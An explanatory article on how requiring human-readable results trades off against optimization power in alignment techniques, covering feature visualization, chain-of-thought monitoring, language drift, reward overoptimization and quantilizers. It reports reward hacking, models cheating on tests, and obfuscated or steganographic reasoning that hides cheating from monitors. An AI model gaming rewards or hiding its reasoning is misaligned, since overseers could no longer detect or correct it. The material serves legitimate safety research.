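# The tradeoff between human legibility and optimization power in AI alignment techniques

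## What do legibility and optimization power mean, and why might they conflict?

AI alignment tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Many alignment techniques search for something, such as an image that shows what part of a network responds to, a prompt that makes a model misbehave, a line of reasoning that ends in a right answer, or an argument that persuades a judge. People usually also want to read what the search finds so they can check it, learn from it, or catch a system doing something wrong. These two aims can conflict because the result that scores best may be unreadable, and a readable result may score worse or give a false picture of how the system works.

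### A search for what excites a neuron

A technique for studying image classifiers gives a simple example. An image classifier is a neural network, a program made of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before and outputs one number, its activation. Training sets the strengths of the connections (the weights) automatically, so nobody decides in advance what a given neuron should respond to, and researchers have to find out afterwards.

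One way to find out what a neuron responds to is to search for the image that activates it most. The search starts from random pixels. It computes how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker (the gradient), adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. If x is the image, a(x) the activation and η a small step size, each step replaces x with x + η∇a(x).

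*Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) reports that optimizing an image only to activate a neuron produces mostly noise, with fine-grained patterns that activate the neuron strongly but resemble nothing in real life. To get something a person can recognize, researchers add pressure toward natural-looking images. For one neuron in the classifier GoogLeNet, a search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes.

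The readable picture of a dog, taken alone, suggested a wrong answer about what the neuron detects. When Olah and colleagues made the search produce several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element seemed to be the texture of fur. Real photographs broadly confirmed this. One that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a texture and color close to dog fur. The noise is a real example of what activates the neuron, but it is of little help in understanding how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs.

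### Language models and their reasoning

Much of the current debate is about text. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To write, it predicts a token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Developers often train these models further by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning is therefore also a search, but over ways of behaving instead of pixels.

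A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working toward an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why this text can be part of the computation rather than just a commentary on it. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information flows from early layers to late ones while the model produces a token. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the tokens the model has already written. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the last therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory.

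When training rewards only the final answer, nobody grades the chain of thought directly, so it can contain whatever helps the model reach the answer, including intentions that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in its output. But nothing guarantees that people can read it. Korbak and colleagues think that models mostly reason in ordinary language because they learned from so much of it. The researchers also cite earlier work in which rewarding outcomes moved models away from legible English, a change known as language drift.

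### Legibility

Legibility is how well a given reader, human or model, can follow a text or image, so it depends on who the reader is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores the legibility of a chain of thought from 0 to 4, taking the person who asked the question as the reader. A flawless derivation in a language other than the question's gets 0, though it can get full marks for coverage, a separate score that measures whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A confused or uninformative text can get a 4 for legibility, as long as the user can follow it.

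Emmons and colleagues chose a human reader partly out of caution. An advanced AI monitor might understand text that a person can't, so they treat human readability as a lower bound. In practice, a language model does the scoring in place of the human.

### Optimization power

Optimization power has a more exact definition, which comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank every possible outcome from best to worst. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the search reached, and compare that with the total:

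power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

If 1,024 candidate images are ranked by how strongly they activate a neuron, finding the best one takes 10 bits of optimization, because each bit halves the number of acceptable images and 1,024 is 2^10. Finding one in the top 32 takes 5 bits, and finding one in the top half takes 1. When some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, the number of bits depends on the probability that an unoptimized process would do at least as well, rather than on a count of outcomes.

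This definition needs a ranking and a baseline, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) states both as assumptions. The baseline matters because a picture of a dog is extremely rare among random grids of pixels but common among photographs of pets. The ranking matters because it usually comes from a proxy score, the measurable quantity that a search maximizes in place of what its designers want. In the neuron example, the proxy score is the activation, but the researchers want to understand the neuron. A search can gain many bits on activation and hardly any on understanding, which is roughly what happens when it returns noise.

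Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores effort, so a lucky guess counts the same as a year of computation if both reach the same result. This is a serious problem when comparing search methods, but it matters less here because how much a legibility requirement hurts performance depends on the result the search reaches. Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody can calculate exact figures for the vast majority of real problems. Experimenters usually report more ordinary measures, such as accuracy or attack success rate.

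### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users come to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers.

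People therefore cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. If they understood the model, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend. Researchers have to use indirect tests instead, such as deleting the words an explanation marks as important and checking whether the model's answer changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Since every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

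An explanation can be legible but unfaithful to the computation it describes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a finding by Jack Lindsey and colleagues that language models add numbers along two parallel pathways. One adds single digits exactly, and the other estimates the size of the result. If such a model explained its sum by the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying, the explanation would be easy to follow but wrong about how the model got the answer.

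The same paper applied an automated pipeline to about 200 addition problems, grouping the model's internal components and giving each group a readable name. Of 1,885 names, only 12 described an arithmetic mechanism. Most named the tokens in the problem. The groups still did well on a standard automated check, which suggests that coherent groups score well whether or not they explain anything.

Conversely, something hard to read can have an important effect, as the noise image does. For an example in text, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small language models to answer questions about events that overlap in time. They used four kinds of reasoning text as training material: raw reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1, summaries of that reasoning, explanations written afterwards, and correct algorithm-generated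 derivations. Training on the raw R1 text led to the highest accuracy in three of the four models.

Four groups of 25 people each rated the readability of one kind of text. R1's text was the most useful for training the models, but it rated lowest. It scored 3.46 out of 5 on whether readers could follow each step without confusion, while the algorithm's derivations scored 4.84 and were among the least useful for training. R1's text is not gibberish, and it is often very wordy, so the extra material may explain the gain. The experiment therefore does not show that poor readability helps.

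Monitorability is a more practical notion than faithfulness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines it in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A chain of thought can leave out a great deal and still be useful for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues note that models exploiting a flaw in a test sometimes write "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and a monitor needs little more than that. But a perfectly readable chain of thought that omits the cheating does not help the monitor. AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening in frontier models, some faster than the researchers expected.

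### Four ways to require legibility

The simplest way to keep results readable is to search only among readable candidates. A researcher might search among images from a generator that has learned to imitate photographs, or among prompts built from ordinary sentences. The search then cannot find anything outside that set. Olah and colleagues point out that with image generators, it may also become hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

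A designer can instead add a penalty and maximize

score(x) − λ × unreadability(x)

where λ sets the exchange rate between the two. An unreadable candidate can still win if its score is high enough. For text, a common stand-in for unreadability is perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average surprise per token. Ordinary prose has low perplexity and gibberish has high perplexity, but a fluent falsehood can have low perplexity too. Restrictions and penalties are both regularizers, meaning terms or limits that favor some solutions over others.

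Filtering discards unreadable results after the search, without changing the search itself. This works well if the search finds a fair number of readable candidates, but it may leave nothing if nearly all the top-ranked candidates are unreadable.

The remaining way is to train on the approval of a reader, either a person or another model, whose verdict on the output becomes part of the reward and so part of the proxy score. This changes the model that produces the text, whereas a restriction, penalty or filter can leave it unchanged. Training will reinforce whatever gets approval, and clear, honest writing is only one way to get it. Legibility pressure is any training signal that rewards text for being readable or acceptable to a reader.

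The distinction between filtering and training is not always clear. Suppose developers use a monitor only to find cheating, then fix the training tasks that allowed it. Korbak and colleagues suggest that, over many training runs, even this might put a kind of evolutionary pressure on the chain of thought, although nobody scored the text directly.

### Why a legibility requirement might do harm

The best readable option can never score higher than the best option overall, and the gap between them depends on how many of the high-scoring options are readable. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, suggests that good answers may be hard to read because much expert skill is hard to explain.

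Kulveit's example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part searches through possible sequences of moves, which a person can inspect. The other part is a neural network that estimates how promising a position is, based on a huge number of past games, and nobody can easily trace its estimates back to particular games. Kulveit thinks human experts are similar. A Go grandmaster who had to justify every move, and play only the moves with the best justifications, would become a much weaker player.

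Kulveit adds that people often seem to reach a conclusion by one process and produce the reasons for it by another. Demanding reasons puts more pressure on the second process without revealing the first. If a critic then refutes the stated reason, the expert may not change their mind, because their conclusion never depended on it. Or the expert may give up a sound judgment because the stated reason was weak. Kulveit still thinks society would gain from somewhat more transparent reasoning, and suggests that people who rely on intuition describe its basis, such as how many similar cases they have seen and how often they were right.

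This argument relies on analogy and personal experience, and it may apply only partly to language models. On hard tasks, a model has to do some of its working in the chain of thought, so the text must reflect at least part of the process that produces the answer. On easy tasks, the text can be unrelated to that process, and Kulveit's description of a separate process that supplies the justifications seems to fit better.

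A legibility requirement could lower performance, as with the grandmaster. This loss is the legibility cost, which some papers call a legibility tax. The requirement could also lower faithfulness, so that the text reads better but reflects less of what the model does. Korbak and colleagues see this as a risk when training rewards a chain of thought for being short, keeping to a style or avoiding offensive content, though they think such training might also lead models to reason more safely.

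The last possibility is hidden behavior, in which a model keeps cheating at a task such as programming but its reasoning no longer mentions the cheating. Reasoning text that omits or disguises what drives the behavior is called obfuscated reasoning. One form is steganography, which hides information inside innocent-looking text. Lower performance shows up in ordinary test scores, but unfaithful text and hidden behavior may not. Hidden behavior can even look like an improvement, because the monitor stops raising alarms.

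## Does requiring readable results always weaken a search?

The best readable option cannot outscore the best option overall, because the readable options are a subset of all the options. The two scores are equal when at least one of the top-scoring options is readable. This is common when many options tie for the top score. For example, if a program gets full marks for passing every test, a huge number of programs get full marks. Some of them are easy to read, so requiring readable code does not lower the best possible score.

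Requiring readable results doesn't always weaken a search, because a real search often fails to find the best option that exists. A search with time to examine only a thousand candidates may do better among readable ones if those tend to be good. If the score that the search maximizes is a proxy, a readable option can also have a lower score and still be the better choice.

### How much does the restriction cost?

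Suppose a search chooses among 2^20 candidates (about a million), one in 1,024 of which is readable, and readability is unrelated to score. An unrestricted search takes the best of all 2^20, which is 20 bits of optimization. A search restricted to the 1,024 readable candidates takes the best of those, which on average ranks about 1,000th overall. That is about 10 bits, so the restricted search loses about 10 bits of optimization.

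To turn bits into scores, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected highest score among n candidates:

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4

The best score is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean for 2^20 candidates and 3.2 for 1,024. The restricted search keeps half the bits but about two thirds of the score, because very high scores are so rare in a bell curve that the last 10 bits add less than the first 10. To make up the difference, the restricted search would need 1,024 times as many candidates.

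The loss in expected best score depends on how scores are distributed. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the restriction would lower the expected best score by only about 0.001. If they followed an exponential distribution, where extreme scores are more common than in a bell curve, it would lower the expected best score by nearly half, from 14.4 to 7.5.

Requiring readability also lowers the best score by less if readable candidates tend to be better. Suppose they score one standard deviation higher on average, with the same spread. The best readable candidate then has an expected score of about 4.2, and the gap between it and the best candidate overall falls from 1.6 to about 0.65. If the advantage were about 1.6 standard deviations, the best candidate overall would be readable roughly half the time. If readable candidates instead scored one standard deviation lower on average,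 the gap would grow to about 2.6.

A language model trained on human writing produces mostly readable text. If half the candidates are readable, rather than one in 1,024, the restriction removes 1 bit of selection and lowers the expected score of the best result by about 0.14 standard deviations.

### Three theorems about language drift

Training can change how much of a model's text is readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study this mathematically and argue that limiting language drift necessarily limits performance. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over texts t, it is

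D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × log(P(t) ÷ Q(t))

To compute it, one draws texts from P and averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each text is under P than under Q. The result is zero if P and Q are identical, and infinite if Q gives zero probability to any text that P sometimes produces. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat, about 1.44 bits, for natural logarithms.

Sullivan and Koller define a model's language drift as D(human‖model), averaged over prompts. Each text consists of reasoning and an answer. Nobody can calculate the human distribution, so they treat it as fixed but unknown. They also assume that texts have a maximum length and that every possible text has a nonzero probability of coming from a human.

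Sullivan and Koller's theorem on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of examples, puts a finite limit on drift from human language. They assume that each successive version of the model fits the examples at least as well as the last, so the model's divergence from the examples never exceeds its starting value. The divergence between human language and the examples is constant, and they combine the two to get the limit. The limit may be enormous, because it depends on the largest ratio between any single text's probability in human language and its probability in the examples.

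For reinforcement learning, the proof assumes a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, whatever the reasoning. It constructs a model that writes the reasoning a human would be least likely to write, then gives the correct answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the original keeps the expected reward at or above its starting level, but pushes the probability of all other reasoning toward zero, so drift grows without limit.

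This proves that the reward allows extreme drift, but not that training will produce it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning tends to reach the solutions to a new task that are closest to the original model. Sullivan and Koller therefore expect drift mainly on tasks the original model cannot do, and their experiments with small models fit this.

The strongest claim is the theorem on reward. For any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a strictly higher expected reward. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct, so every other answer has zero probability. Humans sometimes give those other answers, so this perfect model has infinite drift. Mixing a little of it into the best model within some drift limit increases the reward. The mixture must therefore lie outside the limit, because otherwise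 the original model would not have been the best within it.

Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers cannot make frontier models' reasoning easier to monitor without worsening their performance. They think it may also explain why rewarding the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 for keeping to one language lowered its performance.

### Infinite drift with readable reasoning

The theorem on reward does not show that reasoning must become unreadable. The perfect model has infinite drift because it never gives a wrong answer, and the proof does not depend on how it reasons. A model that always wrote one clear, correct solution to each problem would also have infinite drift, because it would never write anything else that people write. The proof would work even with random strings of letters instead of human language, as long as every possible text had some probability.

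A small calculation shows how little drift high performance might require. Suppose people answer a problem correctly 90% of the time. A model answers correctly with probability 1 − ε, and its reasoning is distributed exactly like that of people who gave the same answer. Its drift in nats is

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ (1 − ε)) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ ε)

The drift is 0.14 nats at 99% accuracy and 1.06 nats at 99.9999%. It grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, as the theorem implies, but very slowly, and the reasoning stays human throughout. On a harder problem that only 1% of people get right, a model with 99% accuracy would have a drift of about 4.5 nats. It would still reason as people do, mostly like the few who succeeded.

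Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift may be entirely in the answers, but they argue that this would still be language drift. If a model kept the human mix of reasoning but gave correct answers on a problem that most people get wrong, it would often follow faulty reasoning with a correct answer, so its words would no longer mean what they used to. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain language more often than people do. That would count as drift by their definition without making the text any harder to read.

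They also acknowledge that they do not know how steeply drift must rise with reward, which probably depends on the task. They think a model may need very little drift to perform some tasks well enough in practice. None of their experiments test the theorem on reward.

Much of the difficulty comes from the direction of the divergence. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, explains that D(reference‖model) becomes infinite if the model drops anything that the reference distribution includes, while D(model‖reference) adds no penalty for a dropped option. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the second direction instead discourages text that is unlikely under the reference. This is closer to what a reader cares about.

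If Sullivan and Koller had used D(model‖human), the theorem on reward would fail. In the example where 90% of people are right, a model that is always right and reasons like those people has a divergence of ln(1 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.11 nats. Any limit above that allows the maximum reward, so loosening it further doesn't increase the reward. D(model‖human) also distinguishes that model from one whose reasoning is as unlike human reasoning as possible, which would have a very large divergence. Both models have infinite drift under Sullivan and Koller's definition. But neither direction measures legibility itself, because a clear explanation in an unusual style still counts as different from human language.

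### When the score is only a proxy

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people want, and pushing that score too high can make the answers worse, a form of reward hacking called overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model to stand in for people and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. One way they optimized the proxy was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed

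gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of D(optimized model‖original model), and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and more optimization after that makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0, then

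expected true score = proxy score × Var(true) ÷ (Var(true) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Under this formula the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the search reaches answers unlike those the proxy learned to judge. For example, a proxy trained on answers where the longer one was usually better may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

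By the same formula, a readability requirement can improve the true result. Suppose the million candidates' scores are proxy scores, and true quality accounts for half the variance in those scores among unreadable candidates but 90% among readable ones, because the judge understands those better. The unrestricted winner, which is almost always unreadable, has a proxy score of 4.9 but an expected true quality of 2.4. The readable winner has a proxy score of 3.2 and an expected true quality of 2.9, so the restriction helps. If fluent writing instead made the judge overlook mistakes, the proxy would be less reliable for readable candidates, and the restriction would do even more harm than it seemed to.

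Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a proxy can support, given the amount of data used to train it. Their mathematical model resembles the worked example. Each answer has an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation σ, and the search learns about these scores only from M comparisons between pairs of answers. The expected improvement in true score is at most

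σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is a limit on D(optimized model‖original model) in nats, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Taking the best of 1,024 answers gives a K of about 5.9, and σ√(2K) is then about 3.4 standard deviations, close to the 3.2 in the worked example. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful limit on K by at most about 1 bit, so steady increases in optimization require exponential increases in data.

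Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used a much larger reward model to provide the true scores. The best achievable true score grew about as slowly as predicted. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, and log M explained 99.0%. The results therefore support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula.

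One remedy is to optimize less. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The paper proves that, for best-of-n and some similar methods, the true score changes direction at most once as optimization increases. A developer who can check some true scores can therefore look for a single turning point.

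Another remedy is to choose randomly among several high-scoring options, favoring those with higher scores. This helped only modestly in robot-control models, according to *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). With 75 candidate actions, no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

A common way to keep a model's text close to ordinary language is to penalize the model during training for diverging from its original version. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings, but it suggests that staying close to the original model may help by limiting optimization, without making the search better at finding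 good answers.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a method that explicitly limits optimization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, and ranks those actions by proxy score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the actions' base probabilities. With q = 0.1 it picks from the top 10%, and with q = 1/1,024 it applies 10 bits of optimization.

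A quantilizer can make an option at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose each option a has base probability D(a) and a hidden cost c(a), never below zero, that the proxy ignores. Then

expected hidden cost ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most 10 times the expected hidden harm of imitating the base distribution. Each extra bit of optimization doubles this limit.

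By the same reasoning, if one text in a million in the base distribution is unreadable, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 returns unreadable text at most about 0.1% of the time. But the limit also applies to excellent solutions, so one with a base probability of one in a billion would appear at most about once in a million tries.

Taylor also proved that, when all a designer knows is the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, no other strategy offers a better guarantee for the same amount of optimization. If a strategy makes some option more than 1/q times as likely, the hidden costs might all be concentrated in that option. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that methods that maximize a weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behavior have the same problem. These methods usually settle on a single option. If that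 option was very rare in the base distribution, its hidden cost could be almost unlimited, and a penalty on unreadable text has the same weakness.

The guarantee holds when options may be much worse than their proxy scores suggest but not much better. If they may be much better but only slightly worse, Carey shows that either imitating people or maximizing the proxy gives a better guarantee. If the errors may be unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

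Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In a pinball game, for example, a player could get a high score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table, which the designer did not want. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents trained to maximize the proxy. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of human players in a task where a one-legged robot had to hop forward. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. The guarantee limits the expected harm from a flawed proxy, but it does not ensure that optimizing the proxy is better than not optimizing at all.

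## Do readable feature visualizations show what a neuron responds to?

Feature visualization, or activation maximization, searches for an image that strongly activates some part of a neural network. People can learn something about what a neuron responds to from readable visualizations, but in experiments they have usually learned as much or more from ordinary photographs. A clear visualization can also mislead, because some of its content may come from the regularizer rather than the network.

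### The objective

As in the first example, the search starts from random pixels, but it usually maximizes the activation minus a penalty:

a(x) − λ × R(x)

Here a(x) is the activation, the regularizer R(x) grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ again sets how much R(x) counts relative to a(x). Each step updates the image along the gradient of the whole expression, while the network's weights stay fixed.

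A feature visualization can target a single neuron or a channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions in the image. It can also target a class score, the number a classifier gives a label such as "dog" before converting the scores into probabilities. *Feature Visualization* reports that optimizing class scores produces better images than optimizing probabilities, perhaps because optimization can raise a class's probability just by removing evidence for the other classes.

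*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this kind of search finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. A very different image might score higher, so researchers often repeat the search from several starting points.

### Why the search produces noise

Without a regularizer, the optimized image is mostly high-frequency noise, in which brightness and color change sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why, but they think the structure of the networks plays an important part. Image classifiers slide small filters across the image, often moving them two pixels at a time to save computation. Some pixels then fall under more filter positions than their neighbors, so they affect the activation more and have larger gradients. This gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, and repeated optimization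 steps add that pattern to the image. Pooling layers, which reduce each small patch to a single value, have a similar effect.

The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person may not notice, but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A small color image contains about 150,000 numbers, and slight changes to each can add up to a large change in activation if they all push it in the same direction. Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and nothing keeps a search that follows activation alone near them.

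Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that these patterns appear less often in networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The noise therefore reflects a network's real sensitivity to patterns that people ignore. It is still a practical problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same artifacts in searches for images that match a concept such as "boat" or "horse", and uses Olah and colleagues' method to avoid them.

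### Four ways to get a readable image

A frequency penalty targets the noise directly. R(x) can be the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, or the search can blur the image slightly at every step. But edges are sharp changes too, so the penalty suppresses real features that a neuron may detect. A filter that blurs smooth areas but preserves edges reduces this problem slightly.

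Another approach is to transform the image at random before each step, so that the search has to find an image that activates the neuron even after small changes. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes disrupt noise that activates the neuron only when every pixel is in exactly the right place.

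The third approach changes how the search represents the image. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of striped waves. Wide stripes (low frequencies) form the broad shapes, and narrow stripes (high frequencies) form the fine detail. Olah and colleagues adjusted the waves instead of the pixels, and scaled them so that broad shapes changed faster than fine detail. They also decorrelated the color channels, which tend to vary together in photographs.

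The Fourier method does not rule out any image, so the noisy images can still score higher, but the search may take much longer to reach them. Olah and colleagues stopped after 2,560 steps and found that the activation kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially. They could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it toward different solutions. Some of the readability may therefore come from stopping early, which limits optimization power.

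The strongest of the four approaches uses a network that has learned to generate realistic images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into an image. They searched for the code that maximizes

a(G(y)) − λ × ‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of the code as a vector. A small penalty, with λ = 0.005, worked best. They also kept each number in the code within a range typical of real images. The results looked far more realistic than earlier visualizations.

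Nguyen and colleagues tried many settings and kept the ones that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was. Choosing settings by eye therefore added a second round of selection for legibility without favoring images that activated the neuron more.

### Is the picture from the neuron or the generator?

A generator that has learned to draw faces may draw one whether or not the neuron detects faces. To test how much their generator contributed to the visualizations, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of normal photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and reassembling them in random order for one classifier, swapping the color channels for another, and blurring them for the third. They used the same generator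 for all three classifiers.

Visualizations of the neurons for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colors and blurred details, while those for normal classes often showed coherent objects with realistic colors. The generator therefore did not simply make every visualization look like a normal object.

In a related test, Nguyen and colleagues examined visualizations that looked odd, such as a school bus off to one side. Only 2% of the training photographs of school buses showed the standard view of a whole bus. When the researchers put the whole-bus photographs in a separate class and trained a new network, the visualization for that class showed entire buses with wheels and windows.

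These tests used neurons that stand for known classes, so the researchers knew what the images should show. A neuron in the middle of a network usually has no known class to check the image against. The generator also worked best on networks with the same design as the one used to train it, and the images got worse as the designs diverged. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the other networks' greater depth might explain the decline instead. Either way, a poor image could reflect a mismatch with the generator rather than anything the neuron does.

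For this reason, Bladon and Bent (2026) did not use a generator in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity from video, and they searched for still images that maximize its predictions for seven brain regions. They limited fine detail but gave the search no information about what objects look like. For a region that responds to faces, all five runs produced eyes, noses or mouths, so these features must have come from the models under study. For a region that responds to places, the runs produced straight lines that did not look like places.

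The best face image had a predicted activation of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent think the search found patterns that raise the predicted activation more than photographs can. They do not conclude that the image is more face-like to the model. A viewer can recognize the face, but the extra activation may come from features the viewer would not notice.

### Fixing the amount of detail

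Each wave in a Fourier transform has a magnitude, which is how strong its stripes are, and a phase, which is where the stripes lie. People recognize objects mainly from the phases. Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, therefore fixes every magnitude at its average across a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases. It maximizes the average, over random transformations τ, of

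a(τ(F⁻¹(r × e^(iφ))))

Here r is the set of fixed magnitudes, φ is the set of phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The method needs no λ because the search cannot add more fine detail than an average photograph contains, though it can still arrange that detail unnaturally.

Fel and colleagues designed MACO for newer, deeper networks, where the ordinary Fourier method fails no matter how many transformations researchers add. On a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic design as a language model, the ordinary method produced images with much more high-frequency content than photographs have.

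They also measured the effect of removing the random transformations. The table gives their results for one vision transformer. Distance is how far the images are from real photographs of the same class in the network's internal representation, so a lower number means more natural images.

| Method | Class score | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with random crops and added noise | 5.05 | 617.9 |
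| MACO with added noise only | 8.18 | 680.1 |
| MACO with neither | 11.7 | 707.3 |
| Fourier method with random transformations | 3.22 | 673.3 |
| Fourier method without them | 12.4 | 735.9 |

Within each method, more natural images had lower class scores, which Fel and colleagues describe as an inherent tradeoff. But with transformations applied, MACO did better than the Fourier method on both naturalness and class score. How much the score falls as images become more legible therefore depends on how researchers enforce legibility, and a better regularizer can improve both.

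Fel and colleagues warn that realistic images may not explain a network well. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern, an image that reveals it may have to differ from natural photographs, and fixing the magnitudes could hide the pattern.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further in using real photographs. Its method starts with photographs that strongly activate a neuron, or photographs of the chosen class, and searches for an image that produces a similar spread of activations in earlier layers, rather than one that maximizes activation. For neurons inside the network, it gives more weight to activations that contribute to the target neuron, so that grass behind an animal does not appear in the image merely because the two often occur together.

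Görgün and colleagues also fed class visualizations back into the networks that had guided the search. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to 21% of images from the Fourier method, 29% from MACO and 99.9% from VITAL. A network can assign an image to another class even when the search has raised the intended class's score, because the search may also add irrelevant features that raise other scores more.

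MACO looks much worse in these results than in Fel and colleagues' own tests, where six other classifiers recognized between 48% and 97% of its images. The two teams used different networks, and each compared its own method with older ones, so the figures may depend heavily on the setup.

In one study, 58 participants rated VITAL's images as clearer than those from competing methods and described them more accurately. But VITAL needs suitable photographs to work from, and if those share a misleading feature, the visualization may share it too. A researcher could also look at the photographs directly instead of generating a visualization from them.

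### Do the images help people predict a network?

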